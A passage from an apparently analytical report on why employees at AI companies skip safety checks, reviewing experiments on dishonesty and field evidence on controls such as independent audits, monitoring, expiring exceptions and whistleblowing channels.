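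Thirty-three of the studies randomly assigned people to a higher or lower reward. Larger rewards increased lying in the message game but had no clear effect in the other three. Even in the message game, the size of the increase in reward didn't predict how much lying increased.

Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019) also found, across 90 studies of die rolls and similar tasks, that people gave up on average about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Raising the payoff 500-fold made little difference, though that only took it from ten cents to $50.

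These results don't fit the simplest version of Becker's deterrence formula. Nobody could catch or punish the liars in these games, so the expected penalty was zero and any gain should have been enough to make people lie. Most people seem to be held back substantially by conscience, the term C in the fuller formula. If C stayed the same as the stakes rose, larger rewards should have tempted more people. C may therefore rise with the reward, perhaps because people feel worse about a more profitable lie.

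Gerlach and colleagues warn that their averages may be wrong because they found signs of publication bias, journals' tendency to publish striking results and leave out dull ones. Data Colada, a blog by researchers who examine published studies, objected that even experiments with the same simple task were too different to combine. That objection applies more to an overall rate of lying than to the 33 comparisons of high and low rewards, because each comparison came from a single study in which everyone had the same task and instructions.

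The experiments give slightly more evidence that targets cause cheating than that large rewards do. A bonus for launching by Friday involves both. If engineers respond as the students did, a company that halves the bonus but keeps the deadline may see little change in how often staff skip tests. Paying the same bonus whenever the tests are finished would remove the deadline that staff could narrowly miss.

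### Choosing not to know

A person can also avoid an obligation by not finding out about it. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, paired strangers and let one of each pair choose between two payments. Option A gave the chooser $6 and the partner $1, while option B gave them $5 each. Spiekermann (2013), in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, reports that 74% of the choosers took option B, giving up $1 so that their partner could have $4 more. This group had only 19 choosers.

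A second group of 32 choosers knew what they would earn but not what their partners would get. There was an even chance that the partners' payments were swapped between the two options, which would make option A better for both players. Choosers could click a button to find out for free, but 44% didn't, and 86% of those took the $6. Among those who clicked and learned that the payments were the original ones, only 25% took it.

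A small gap in knowledge can do a lot of harm. If people were equally likely to click whichever way the payments went, about 52% of the second group would have taken an extra dollar at a cost of four dollars to their partner, twice the 26% who did so in the first group. A product manager can stay ignorant in a similar way, by not asking whether a new feature needs a safety review. Asking is easy, but the answer may delay the launch.

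The result has held up well for such a small experiment. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed it in an experiment where even the experimenters could not tell who had made which choice. *Ignorance by choice*, by Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, later combined the decisions of 6,531 participants in experiments of this type. According to Neuroscience News, 40% of people avoided learning the consequences of their choices, and people were 15.6 percentage points more likely to be generous when researchers told them the consequences than when they could choose not to know.

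But the effect varies a lot. In *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, Grossman and Hua (2025) found that between 16% and 73% of participants stayed ignorant in 14 studies of the game, and 45% did overall. They also list experiments that found no effect, including some in Norway and some about donations. Part of the ignorance may be inattention, because the data don't distinguish people who overlook the button from those who deliberately avoid it.

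Two of the influences they describe, time pressure and defaults, matter for release reviews. Time pressure made people more likely to stay ignorant, which fits the complaints of staff who work to launch dates. In one study of defaults, far fewer people stayed ignorant when they had to choose whether to see the information, and fewer still when they were shown it unless they declined. This supports requiring every team to answer a question about which policies apply, though that won't always be enough, since many people in another experiment actively chose not to know.

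### Reading a vague rule in one's own favor

People in the wiggle-room game are unsure of the facts. Spiekermann describes an experiment by James Konow, published in 2000, that comes closer to the problem with a vague policy, which is that people are unsure of the rule. Participants each folded ten letters and put them into envelopes. Konow credited some people with 55 to 75 cents per letter and others with 25 to 45 cents, and told them that the difference was arbitrary. The member of each pair with the higher rate then divided the pair's total earnings.

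This person could call either of two rules fair. Equal work might deserve equal pay, or each person might deserve the money credited to them. The dividers kept 59% on average, which could have been selfishness, so Konow asked them to divide money between two strangers paid at the same two pay rates, when they had nothing to gain. They still gave more to the stranger with the higher rate. A comparison group that had never divided money for itself split the strangers' earnings equally.

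After Konow excluded people whose choices didn't fit either account, 39% of the dividers showed this bias. They appear to have adopted the rule that suited them and then applied it sincerely to others. Spiekermann points out that they may instead have identified with the stranger who had been in their position.

A similar bias affects what people think others will accept. In an experiment by Cristina Bicchieri and Alex Chavez, one player proposed how to divide $10 and the other could reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. The proposer could offer an equal split, keep $8, or let a coin flip decide between the two. The coin flip gave the proposer more on average, and 81% of proposers called it fair, compared with 51% of receivers. Proposers guessed that 76% of receivers would think it fair, while receivers guessed 46%.

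Both experiments suggest that an engineer can misread a vague policy in a convenient direction and honestly believe the result. This complicates the earlier test for honest confusion, which was whether a person also makes mistakes that hurt them, because someone whose mistakes always help them may still be sincere. In either case, a company can have the rule interpreted by someone who gains nothing from the launch. Konow's comparison group, which had no stake, had no trouble finding the equal split.

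### Die rolls that supply an excuse

*Justified ethicality* (Shalvi, Dana and colleagues, 2011) tested whether people lie more when they have an excuse ready. Participants rolled a die under a cup, looked at it through a small hole and reported the number, earning more for higher numbers. Nobody else could see the result. About 60 people rolled once. About 60 others rolled three times, supposedly to check that the die was fair, but the instructions said that only the first roll counted.

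An honest group should report an average of 3.5 and claim a six about 17% of the time, whether its members roll once or three times. If people instead report the best of three rolls, the average rises to about 4.96 and they claim a six about 42% of the time, since the chance of at least one six is 1 − (5/6)³. Reports from people who rolled three times resembled this best-of-three pattern, while reports from people who rolled once looked close to honest.

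People who rolled once could have claimed a six just as safely and for the same money as people who had extra rolls. Shalvi and colleagues concluded that seeing a better number on an extra roll made the lie feel more legitimate. In a further test, participants judged a lie less unethical when the liar had seen the reported number on a roll that didn't count.

Bassarak, Leib and colleagues (2017), in *What Provides Justification for Cheating*, repeated the three-roll version with 181 German students, who could earn €1 to €6. Some students made the two extra rolls themselves, while others saw rolls made by another participant. Both groups lied to about the same extent, so seeing a better number seems to be enough, even if someone else rolled it. But no group rolled only once, so the experiment could not retest whether extra rolls increase lying. The researchers also calculated that it had only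 a 66% chance of detecting a small-to-medium difference between the groups.

An exception in a policy could work the same way. If the greetings company's policy permits parody, an engineer who wants to use the actor's voice can easily picture a permitted version, such as a comic impression that mocks the actor's films. The engineer then calls the cloned voice a parody, just as the die roller reports a number that did come up, but on the wrong roll. Meta's exception for parody may have had this effect on the makers of its celebrity chatbots.

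This step is an inference, because none of these experiments involved a written exception or an employee. Some research makes it more plausible. *Motivated Counterfactual Thinking and Moral Inconsistency* (Effron and colleagues, 2024) argues that imagined alternatives are especially useful as excuses because people can invent them without gathering facts. A written exception may be a stronger excuse than a die roll, since the engineer can show it to a manager. But the engineer may sincerely believe that the product is a parody, whereas the die roller knows which roll counts.

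An AI company could test the inference directly by giving half its staff a policy with a parody exception and the other half the same policy without one, then asking each group which chatbots on a list of proposals comply. If the group with the exception approved more bots that contained no parody, staff would be using the exception as an excuse.

### When a weak penalty is worse than none

Gerlach and colleagues excluded experiments in which liars could be punished, so their results don't cover penalties. Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick studied penalties in three laboratory experiments, published in 1999 as *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation*. Participants played managers of factories that released a toxic gas. The industry had agreed to run expensive cleaning equipment most of the time, and each manager could save money by running it less. Some participants were also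 told that they faced a small chance of an inspection, followed by a small fine.

Tenbrunsel and Messick found that people facing a weak penalty cooperated less than people facing none, although the deterrence formula implies that even a weak penalty should help a little. When asked what kind of decision they were making, participants facing a fine were more likely to call it a business decision and less likely to call it an ethical one. The fine seemed to make people think about costs instead of right and wrong, and a small fine was then easy to ignore. A stronger penalty could restore cooperation, because a large fine matters to people who are weighing costs.

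In the formula, the penalty raises p × S but may lower C. Suppose the greetings company introduces a reprimand with an expected cost of $500 for skipping the consent step. If the reprimand also makes the head of product feel $2,000 less guilty about skipping it, the breach becomes $1,500 more attractive.

The best-known evidence comes from a field study, *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), in which Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini followed ten day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centers began charging parents 10 shekels, a little under $3, for collecting a child more than ten minutes late. Late collections rose to about twice their earlier rate and stayed there after the centers dropped the fine in the seventeenth week. There was no such increase at the four centers without a fine.

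Parents may have begun to treat lateness as a service they could buy. The fine may also have taught them that nothing worse than a $3 charge would happen. The second explanation applies more easily to an AI company, where staff may not know how it punishes breaches until they see a colleague receive only a mild warning. The first applies less well because an engineer normally can't pay to skip a test. But a waiver form that managers routinely sign could have a similar effect if staff came to think that completing it made skipping the test acceptable.

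Both studies tested very small penalties, and the day-care experiment involved only ten centers, so neither shows that companies should avoid penalties. The results are a further reason to make any penalty large enough and likely enough to matter, and to keep explaining why the rule exists.

### Honesty pledges

Signing a promise takes almost no time, which makes it an attractive control for a company that doesn't want to slow its launches. In 2012, Lisa Shu and four colleagues reported that people filled in forms more honestly if they signed a declaration of honesty before they started instead of after they finished. In their first laboratory experiment, 37% of those who signed before overstated their results, compared with 79% of those who signed after. They also reported a field test with thousands of a car insurer's customers.

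In 2020, the same five researchers and two others tried to confirm the finding. They found no benefit from signing first in five new experiments with 4,559 people in total, or in a close repetition of the original laboratory experiment with 1,235 people, roughly 12 times as many as in the original. In 2021, researchers who check published data reported that someone had fabricated the insurance data. The mileages were spread evenly from zero to 50,000 and then stopped, unlike real drivers' mileages. The journal retracted the paper that year, so it is not reliable evidence that moving a signature makes staff more honest.

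A much larger experiment, published by Janis Zickfeld and colleagues in 2024, tested what people promise rather than where they sign, and had better results. They recruited 21,506 people in Britain and the United States for an online game in which participants earned money and then reported their income for tax. They randomly assigned each person to one of 21 honesty oaths or to no oath. Ten of the oaths significantly increased the tax people paid, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points, and the best one nearly halved evasion. We would expect only about one of the 21 oaths to show a significant result by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

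The other 11 oaths had no clear effect, and neither experts nor ordinary people predicted which would work best, so a company should test the wording of a pledge before relying on it. The participants also made their promise just before they reported their income, whereas an engineer might sign a code of conduct in January and skip a test in October. The results therefore support a short statement on the release form more strongly than an annual signature.

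### How far the results reach into an AI company

The experiments best support the idea that people use uncertainty in their own favor. Researchers have repeated the wiggle-room game many times, and its results fit the ambiguity explanation if a policy leaves doubt about what it requires. Support for the carve-out explanation is weaker because it depends on the comparison with die rolls. There is some evidence that hard targets encourage dishonesty, but little that large rewards do. The effect of weak enforcement is the hardest to judge. Many people stayed honest in games with no enforcement, which suggests that a lack of penalties is rarely enough to cause a breach, but the studies of weak penalties are old and small.

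About 77% of the experiments that Gerlach and colleagues analyzed used students. This may not matter much, because non-students behaved similarly in most of the games. The setting probably matters more, since lying was 13 percentage points lower in field experiments than in laboratory experiments after accounting for other differences between the studies.

The stakes in the experiments were also much lower. A student could earn at most $14 from the word game, and nobody risked losing a job. An engineer at a leading AI company has far more to gain from a successful launch and far more to lose if caught. The first could encourage cheating and the second could deter it, so the experiments can't show whether well-paid engineers would cheat more or less than students.

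The harm to other people also differs. In the message game, people sent fewer false messages when their lies cost the other player more. A skipped safety test could harm millions of strangers the engineer can't picture, but the harm may never happen. That risk may restrain engineers less than one partner's loss restrains players, though engineers also know that the damage could be far greater.

Finally, most of the participants decided alone and finished within an hour. At an AI company, a breach often requires several people to help or keep quiet. A colleague might stop it by objecting, or make it easier by supplying an excuse. Teams also remember what happened after their last product launch, and a one-session experiment can't reproduce how such experience changes their decisions over time. The engineers Vaughan studied came to accept damage to the shuttle over several years.

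## Field tests of controls in other industries

Field studies follow people for months or years at jobs they want to keep, which the laboratory experiments could not do. The best ones cover restaurant servers, hospital staff and pollution auditors. Most of the rules in these studies are much clearer than a safety framework. For example, a restaurant doesn't need an advisory group to decide whether a waiter stole the price of a drink.

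### Monitoring restaurant servers

American restaurant servers have a trick called the "wagon wheel". After a customer pays for a drink, the server uses the computer to move that drink to the bill of someone else who ordered the same thing. The server then reprints the first bill without the drink and pockets the difference.

*Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013) studied 392 restaurants from five chains that installed software to detect such tricks. Every week the software sent managers a report naming the servers involved. The vendor's installation team set the schedule, so the installation dates had little to do with a restaurant's level of theft. This let the researchers compare restaurants that had the software with those still waiting for it. The vendor also ran the software on old records, which revealed thefts from before managers began receiving reports.

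The theft that the software could identify fell by about $24 a week per restaurant, or 22%. The reduction grew from $7 in the first month to $48 in the third. The researchers couldn't observe every restaurant for that long, so part of the growth may reflect which ones remained in the data. A few managers fired the servers the software identified, but most were reluctant to because training replacements was expensive, so they told staff about the software or dropped hints instead. Almost all of the improvement came from existing servers stealing less.

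A higher chance of detection apparently deterred the servers, even with mild penalties. But they also had little to lose by stopping, since identified theft averaged $108 a week in a restaurant with about 15 servers, or roughly $7 each. Just making the breach visible would be much less likely to deter the head of product at the greetings company, who would earn a $40,000 bonus by launching on Monday.

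Weekly revenue rose by $2,975, more than 100 times the fall in identified theft. Servers may have worked harder for tips to replace the money they had been stealing, or the software may have stopped far more theft than it could prove. The working paper concluded that misconduct is "primarily a result of managerial policies". The published version of *Cleaning House* (2015) concludes only that such policies can influence it.

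The restaurants did not receive the software at random, but an earlier field experiment on call centers supports the main result. As Pierce and colleagues describe it, a higher audit risk led some workers to fabricate fewer donation reports.

Theft hurts a restaurant, so its managers had good reason to act on the weekly report. But skipping a safety test may help an AI company launch on time, and the manager who receives the report may have approved the shortcut. This kind of monitoring is better suited to breaches that managers want to stop, such as an unauthorized edit to a system prompt, than to approved deviations.

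### Hospital badges, and what happened after they were gone

Hospital staff know they should wash their hands before seeing a patient, but often don't. Staats, Dai and colleagues analyzed records from 71 hospital units where caregivers wore electronic badges (*Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring*, 2017). The badges recorded when a caregiver entered a patient's room and whether they used the soap or sanitizer dispenser.

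Average compliance rose from about 40% to about 55%, according to RFID Journal's *Researchers Say RFID-Related Process Improvements Require Managerial Commitment* (2016). The improvement lasted much longer than the restaurant study could have shown, but UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing* reports that dispenser use peaked in the 20th month and by the third year had fallen back to its level in the first month of monitoring. That was still well above the level before monitoring, and the researchers calculated that a decline at that rate would take ten years to erase the whole gain.

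Twelve units stopped using the badges, typically after about a year, when budgets ran out. Some kept counting how often staff used the dispensers. In the units that stopped, compliance had been about 46% before the badges arrived and fell to about 44% after they were gone.

The researchers suggest that monitoring had replaced the staff's own reasons for washing their hands, and that those reasons did not return when it ended. Staff may also have taken the end of monitoring as a sign that managers no longer cared. Handwashing fell only about two percentage points below its starting level, and the units that stopped monitoring were not chosen at random, so it is uncertain whether ending monitoring caused that drop. There is stronger evidence that the entire gain was lost. Staff had washed their hands more often for about a year without it becoming a habit.

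An AI company that responds to a scandal by checking every prompt edit should therefore expect to keep paying for the checks. Good results in the first six months would be weak evidence of how well the checks will work in the third year, when the staff who remember the scandal may have left and the checks are competing with other projects for money.

Compliance rose in 55 of the 71 units but did not improve in the other 16. Staats and colleagues found larger gains in units that had complied better to begin with. *Obstacles to the successful introduction of an electronic hand hygiene monitoring system* (Levin, Razon and colleagues, 2019) describes an intensive care unit where a similar system failed and the hospital removed it.

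Even where the badges worked, they measured dispenser use, which is easier to record than clean hands or infections. AI companies are also tempted to measure what is easy to record, such as the number of completed test reports. But a tester can complete a report by trying a few thousand banned keywords, as Ren and colleagues found in China.

### Who pays the auditor

Factories can benefit from breaking pollution rules, so they resemble a company that gains from an early launch more closely than restaurants do. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute had to hire an auditor to measure their emissions in three seasons a year. The rules looked strict, since an audit firm could not work for the same plant for more than three years in a row and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports.

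But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the area, cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors could not have taken all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year trial of a different system. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to it and left the rest under the old rules. They made four changes:

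- **Assignment:** The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- **Payment:** A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- **Back-checks:** Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings again, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Pay for accuracy:** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

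The researchers also sent the engineering colleges to some plants under the old system. For one air pollutant, fine particles from boilers, auditors there had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, but the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors had placed 73% of plants just below the limit, in a range where only 19% belonged. The students who lied in Schweitzer and colleagues' word game also tended to claim they had only just succeeded.

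Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported that a plant was within the limit in about 29% of readings. The new system cut that figure by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came from the system and not from hiring more honest auditors.

Pollution also fell, though less sharply. About six months after the last audits, average emissions at plants in the new system were lower by 0.21 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely readings varied). Most of the change was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system increased the measured reduction, which shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the highest readings. They had good reason to think those readings were genuine, since the plants had long records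 of violations.

The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily have been chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator reserving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, which left plants slightly over it with less to fear from an honest report. Accurate audits changed what plants did only where bad results had consequences, so an AI company whose leaders can accept any remaining risk might receive an honest audit and release the model anyway.

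The trial tested all four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Two findings hint at separate effects. The pollution that auditors reported jumped when pay for accuracy began, and auditors working under the old system became more accurate after one of their plants had received a back-check. The researchers argue that the changes depend on each other. A generous fee does little if the plant can still choose a lenient auditor, and assigning auditors at random doesn't help much when the fee won't cover the measurements. A company that pays outside evaluators well but still picks them has no reason to expect an 80% improvement.

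More inspections without this change in incentives worked less well. According to a summary of the project's grant on Grantome, a companion study of ordinary inspections found that the same regulator had to inspect and threaten many additional plants to get a few to clean up.

Gujarat eventually made the audit reform permanent, but slowly, despite unusually strong evidence for it. According to 3ie (2019), an organization that funded the trial, the regulator formally approved random assignment, a fixed fee and rechecks by academic auditors in 2012 but didn't introduce them until January 2015.

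### Voluntary promises under outside pressure

Gujarat's plants had to be audited, whereas most AI safety frameworks began as voluntary promises. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied when companies keep such promises, using data on American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003.

Facilities were more likely to keep their promises if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to if they had promised under an explicit threat of punishment, or if they had a poor record of obeying the law. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

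In an earlier paper, the same researchers studied a self-policing program run by the US Environmental Protection Agency. Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008) reports that plants that promised to police themselves had, on average, fewer accidents that released toxic pollution, and that regulators then inspected them less. But the researchers found these effects only at plants with clean records.

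The same discouraging pattern appeared in the hospitals, where monitoring helped most in units that already complied better. If it holds for AI companies, a new promise from a company with repeated failures deserves less trust than the same promise from a company with a good record. xAI, for example, promised better monitoring before the July 2025 posts.

The findings on surveillance and threats concern different moments, so they need not conflict. Surveillance matters after the promise, when staff decide whether to do the work. Threats made before the promise may attract companies that mainly want the threat to go away. They may also lead managers to treat the promise as a business question rather than an ethical one, as small fines seemed to do in the laboratory. Short and Toffel did not assign threats or inspections at random, so these are only possible explanations. Another is that regulators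 threaten companies they already distrust.

Customers can also put pressure on firms. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, found that Chinese firms certified to an international management standard chose how fully to comply with it, depending partly on whether customers monitored them and would punish a failure. Firms held the same certificate however fully they complied, which is close to what Meyer and Rowan meant by decoupling.

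The finding about competitors may be the most useful one for AI companies. OpenAI reserved the right to lower its safeguards after a rival's release, and Anthropic cited less careful rivals when it dropped its promise to pause alone. A regulator would weaken that argument by inspecting all the leading developers, but strengthen it by inspecting only the most cooperative one.

### Why more internal reports can be a good sign

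Auditors and regulators can miss things that ordinary employees see every day. A speak-up channel lets staff report a suspected breach, with protection from retaliation. It's hard to judge a channel by the number of reports it receives, because that number depends on both how much goes wrong and how willing people are to report it.

Suppose one company has 100 breaches a year and staff report 5% of them, while another has 40 and staff report half. The first company receives five reports and the second receives 20, so a board that looked only at the number of reports would wrongly conclude that the second company had more breaches.

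Stubben and Welch's *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020) analyzes nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded American companies. In their summary of an earlier version, *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), companies that used their systems one standard deviation more actively had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the next year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, the differences were 6.9% and 20.4%.

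The likely explanation is that managers hear about problems early enough to fix them. Companies with more internal reports did not have more reports to regulators, though they might have if misconduct were simply more common there. Companies with weaker corporate governance used their internal reporting systems less.

But well-run companies may have both employees who trust them more and fewer lawsuits, even if the reports change nothing. Stubben and Welch argue that serious misconduct would increase both reports and lawsuits, so it cannot explain why companies with more reports face fewer lawsuits. Their argument does not rule out good management as the explanation. The data also came from NAVEX Global, which runs reporting systems and promoted the result. In a press release (NAVEX Global, 2019), its chief executive said boards could treat hotline data as "a key indicator of workplace culture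 health".

A high number of internal reports is not a good sign by itself, because the number can also rise for bad reasons. An AI company would learn more from how many reports investigators confirmed, how long the investigations took, and whether any launch changed as a result. For example, the two OpenAI employees who warned executives about monitoring would have added to the count, but they said nothing changed.

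### Training and codes of conduct

Most large companies have a code of conduct and an annual course on it, but the evidence that codes work is weak. *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño, 2010) combined three decades of research on unethical choices at work. After accounting for other features of the organization, it found no detectable benefit from merely having a code, though enforcing one was associated with fewer unethical choices. Much of the underlying research relied on surveys, so it can't establish that enforcement was the cause, but it gives no support for publishing a policy without enforcing it.

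The evidence for training is better and comes from a natural experiment in finance. In 2010, the exam that many American investment advisers must pass began to cover rules and ethics less and technical material more. *Can Ethics Be Taught?* (Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter, 2020) compared advisers who worked for the same employer in the same place and year but had passed different versions. Those who had passed the version with more on rules and ethics were about one-quarter less likely to commit misconduct. They were also more likely to leave employers that became involved in scandals, which suggests that they had learned more than a list of rules.

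The advisers were not randomly assigned a version of the exam, so people who qualified before 2010 may differ from later ones in ways the comparison does not account for. They also had to study for the exam, because it decided whether they could do the job. The result is therefore not evidence that a 20-minute video works when engineers play it in another window.

### Ranking the controls

The table ranks the controls by the strength of the field evidence that they change conduct, not by the size of the change. Three conditions recur: the conduct must be observable, the rule must be clear, and the checker must be independent of the people being checked.

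| Control | Best field evidence | What it needs | Whether an AI company has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Auditors whom someone else assigns, pays and rechecks | Randomized trial at 473 plants over two years | An independent checker, a measurable limit and consequences for exceeding it | Mostly no. Companies choose their outside assessors, and many thresholds depend on judgment |
| 2. Monitoring of individuals | Staggered introduction in 392 restaurants; up to three and a half years of records from 71 hospital units | Observable acts, and managers who want to stop the breach and keep paying attention | Yes for prompt edits and public launches; no for judgments about whether a safeguard is good enough |
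| 3. Training with an exam that matters | Natural experiment among investment advisers | A clear rule to teach | Partly. "No prompt edit without review" is easy to teach, but the disputed row in OpenAI's framework is not |
| 4. Voluntary promises under outside surveillance | Ten years of data on American industrial facilities, without random assignment | Inspectors who can see daily conduct, at competitors too | Partly. Some laws require disclosure, but outsiders see little of the work before a release |
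| 5. Speak-up channels | Correlations at more than 1,000 companies | Staff who trust the channel, and a recipient who can act | Doubtful, since AIWI's interviewees often did not know or trust their company's system |
| 6. A code of conduct alone | A meta-analysis that found no detectable benefit | Enforcement | Every leading company has written policies, but Meta and xAI have both admitted failures to enforce theirs |

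Independent auditing ranks first because of the randomized trial, but that trial covered only one regulator in one state. Monitoring is the easiest to adopt now, since a company already keeps records of who changed its code and who published a chatbot. It would probably have identified the person behind the May 2025 edit to Grok within minutes. It would have helped much less with OpenAI's decision to keep testing after the June 2026 alert, because the people responsible already knew about the alert and thought they could continue.

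AI companies would also have to adapt the random back-checks. Gujarat's auditors took thousands of readings, so each auditor could expect a check eventually. An AI company might release only five major models in a year. If an outsider rechecked each one with a probability of 20%, the chance of a year with no checks would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Random checks make sense for prompt edits, chatbot approvals and individual test results, which are numerous. Major releases are few and important enough for someone independent to check every one.

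## The controls AI companies have now and how well they work

AI companies already use versions of some controls that worked in factories and restaurants, but they publish little about the results. Outsiders seldom hear about a launch that a reviewer stopped, so most of the public evidence comes from cases where a control failed. This evidence probably makes internal controls look worse than they are.

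### Release gates and who can overrule them

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on the dangers of its models every three to six months. Staff experts draft the report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose the board, only after making the decision.

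If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already create, the board and the trust have to approve the report themselves. A stricter check makes sense here, because leaders who fear falling behind will find that argument attractive. But the two executives approve the report first, so they can influence how much the case appears to depend on it.

OpenAI's chief executive also has the final say on releases, though the board can reverse those decisions. In August 2026 the company dissolved its Preparedness team and gave its work on monitoring catastrophic risks to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the change would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", CTech reported.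 Safety staff who work alongside developers may learn of a problem months earlier than a separate team would. But they may also answer to managers with launch dates to meet, so Barkett and colleagues recommended keeping safety staff outside that chain of command. It will probably matter more who decides these employees' pay and promotion than which team they belong to.

OpenAI's training pause in August 2026 is the best evidence that a gate can work, but it followed the Hugging Face break-in, so we can't learn much from it about whether the gate would work in an ordinary month.

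A pre-release safety review can also fail when a business partner already has the model. A former employee testified that Microsoft released a version of GPT-4 in India before OpenAI's safety board had evaluated it. Anthropic partly addresses this problem by having its Responsible Scaling Officer review major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for consistency with its Responsible Scaling Policy.

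### A second approval for live changes

Software can enforce a two-person rule by blocking a change until a second person approves it and by recording both names. xAI promised this kind of mandatory review after the May 2025 edit to Grok, but has not published any record of edits that the review blocked.

Anthropic described a related control in October 2024, in a list of security plans that it called non-binding. To get temporary access to model weights, an employee would have to give a reason, confirm the request with a hardware security device and get a colleague's approval. Anthropic also planned to require code review for its live systems. These measures were meant to stop theft of the weights, and the list doesn't mention system prompts, so it isn't evidence that a second person checks the instructions Anthropic gives Claude.

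Whoever administers the software can usually turn off the approval requirement. The second person may also approve changes without reading them carefully, as Grok's reviewers apparently did in February 2025, or may be too junior to refuse a founder. Anthropic plans to supplement approvals by keeping central logs of all critical AI development work and using AI to search them for problems, including "concerning behavior by insiders". Such a search could find a change that two colleagues had agreed to hide. It would be much less effective against a change the chief executive wanted, because the people who receive the alert work for the chief executive.

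### Exceptions that expire

A company that lets staff depart from a rule can require them to record the rule, the reason, the person who approved the exception and the date it ends. On that date, the company takes the product down unless someone approves the exception again. Without an end date, an exception lasts until somebody objects. Meta's explanation that the celebrity chatbots were "product testing" would be easier to believe if the company could produce such a record from before the launch.

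Anthropic records deviations from its protections but sets no expiry date for them. In its Risk Reports, it must disclose noteworthy cases in which its protections differed, even temporarily, from those described in the previous report. For lasting changes, it promises only a "strong attempt" to avoid significantly increasing the risk. Reports can be up to six months apart, so the public may learn of a deviation months after it began.

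Someone outside the team that benefits from an exception should decide whether to renew it. Otherwise a manager can renew it every month, each time on the grounds that no one has complained since the last renewal. The engineers Vaughan studied came to accept more and more damage to the shuttle in this way.

### Checks triggered by reach, and random checks

A company can also require a new review when a product reaches a certain number of people. This especially limits use of the testing exemption, because a chatbot with a large public audience is hard to describe as a test.

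Suppose Meta had reviewed any chatbot built by its staff once it reached 10,000 interactions. The product leader's bots eventually had more than 10 million in total. If one bot had received all of them, its review would have started within the first 0.1%. Even if she had spread them equally over ten bots, each would have reached the threshold within the first 1% of its own traffic.

Meta already displayed these counts to users, so the trigger would have cost little to build.

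Random checks can find breaches in products that few people use. In a second illustration, a company's staff build a large number of products, five of which breach its policy, and the company checks a random 10% of them. Each breach has a 90% chance of escaping, so the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

The company would have to check about 37% of the products to have a 90% chance of catching at least one breach. These figures assume that a reviewer recognizes every breach. If reviewers recognized only half of them, checking 10% of the products would catch at least one breach about 23% of the time.

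A 41% chance is useful to a company that wants to know whether it has a problem, particularly if it repeats the check every quarter. But the check would do little to deter a person deciding whether to break a rule, who faces only a 10% chance of being checked. The head of product at the greetings company stood to gain a $40,000 bonus, so at those odds the penalty would have to exceed $400,000 to deter them.

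### Pay and promotion

Deng and colleagues found that good documentation counts toward performance targets at some companies. This gives staff a reason to complete the paperwork, whether or not it makes the product safer. Anthropic's policy gives the Responsible Scaling Officer the job of ensuring safety work has enough resources, but it does not tie anyone's pay or promotion to compliance.

A bonus for having no reported breaches would encourage a team to stop reporting them. A launch bonus paid only after the tests should be the same whether or not they find a problem. Senior managers could still exempt a favored team from these rules, so the board would need to see any exemptions.

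### How Anthropic staff report a breach

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, and Anthropic published its policy on reporting noncompliance in December 2025. AIWI found that Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Mistral had published nothing or only fragments. Anthropic's policy covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, so an employee who discovered a colleague breaking the usage policy would have to use a different procedure.

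A report should go through the following steps. They combine AIWI's description of the original version with changes Anthropic made in 2026.

1. Employees and board members can report a suspected breach. The wording also seems to cover research partners and organizations that evaluate Anthropic's models.
2. Someone who is unsure whether a breach has occurred can make an informal inquiry first, an option Anthropic added in February 2026.
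3. The person reports to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to another recipient, at least one of whom must be an executive who does not report to that officer. The report can be anonymous.
4. If the report is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The version AIWI reviewed sent such reports to Anthropic's president, who is another executive.
5. Anthropic investigates promptly and records what it finds. If the report is correct, it takes "appropriate and proportional corrective action".
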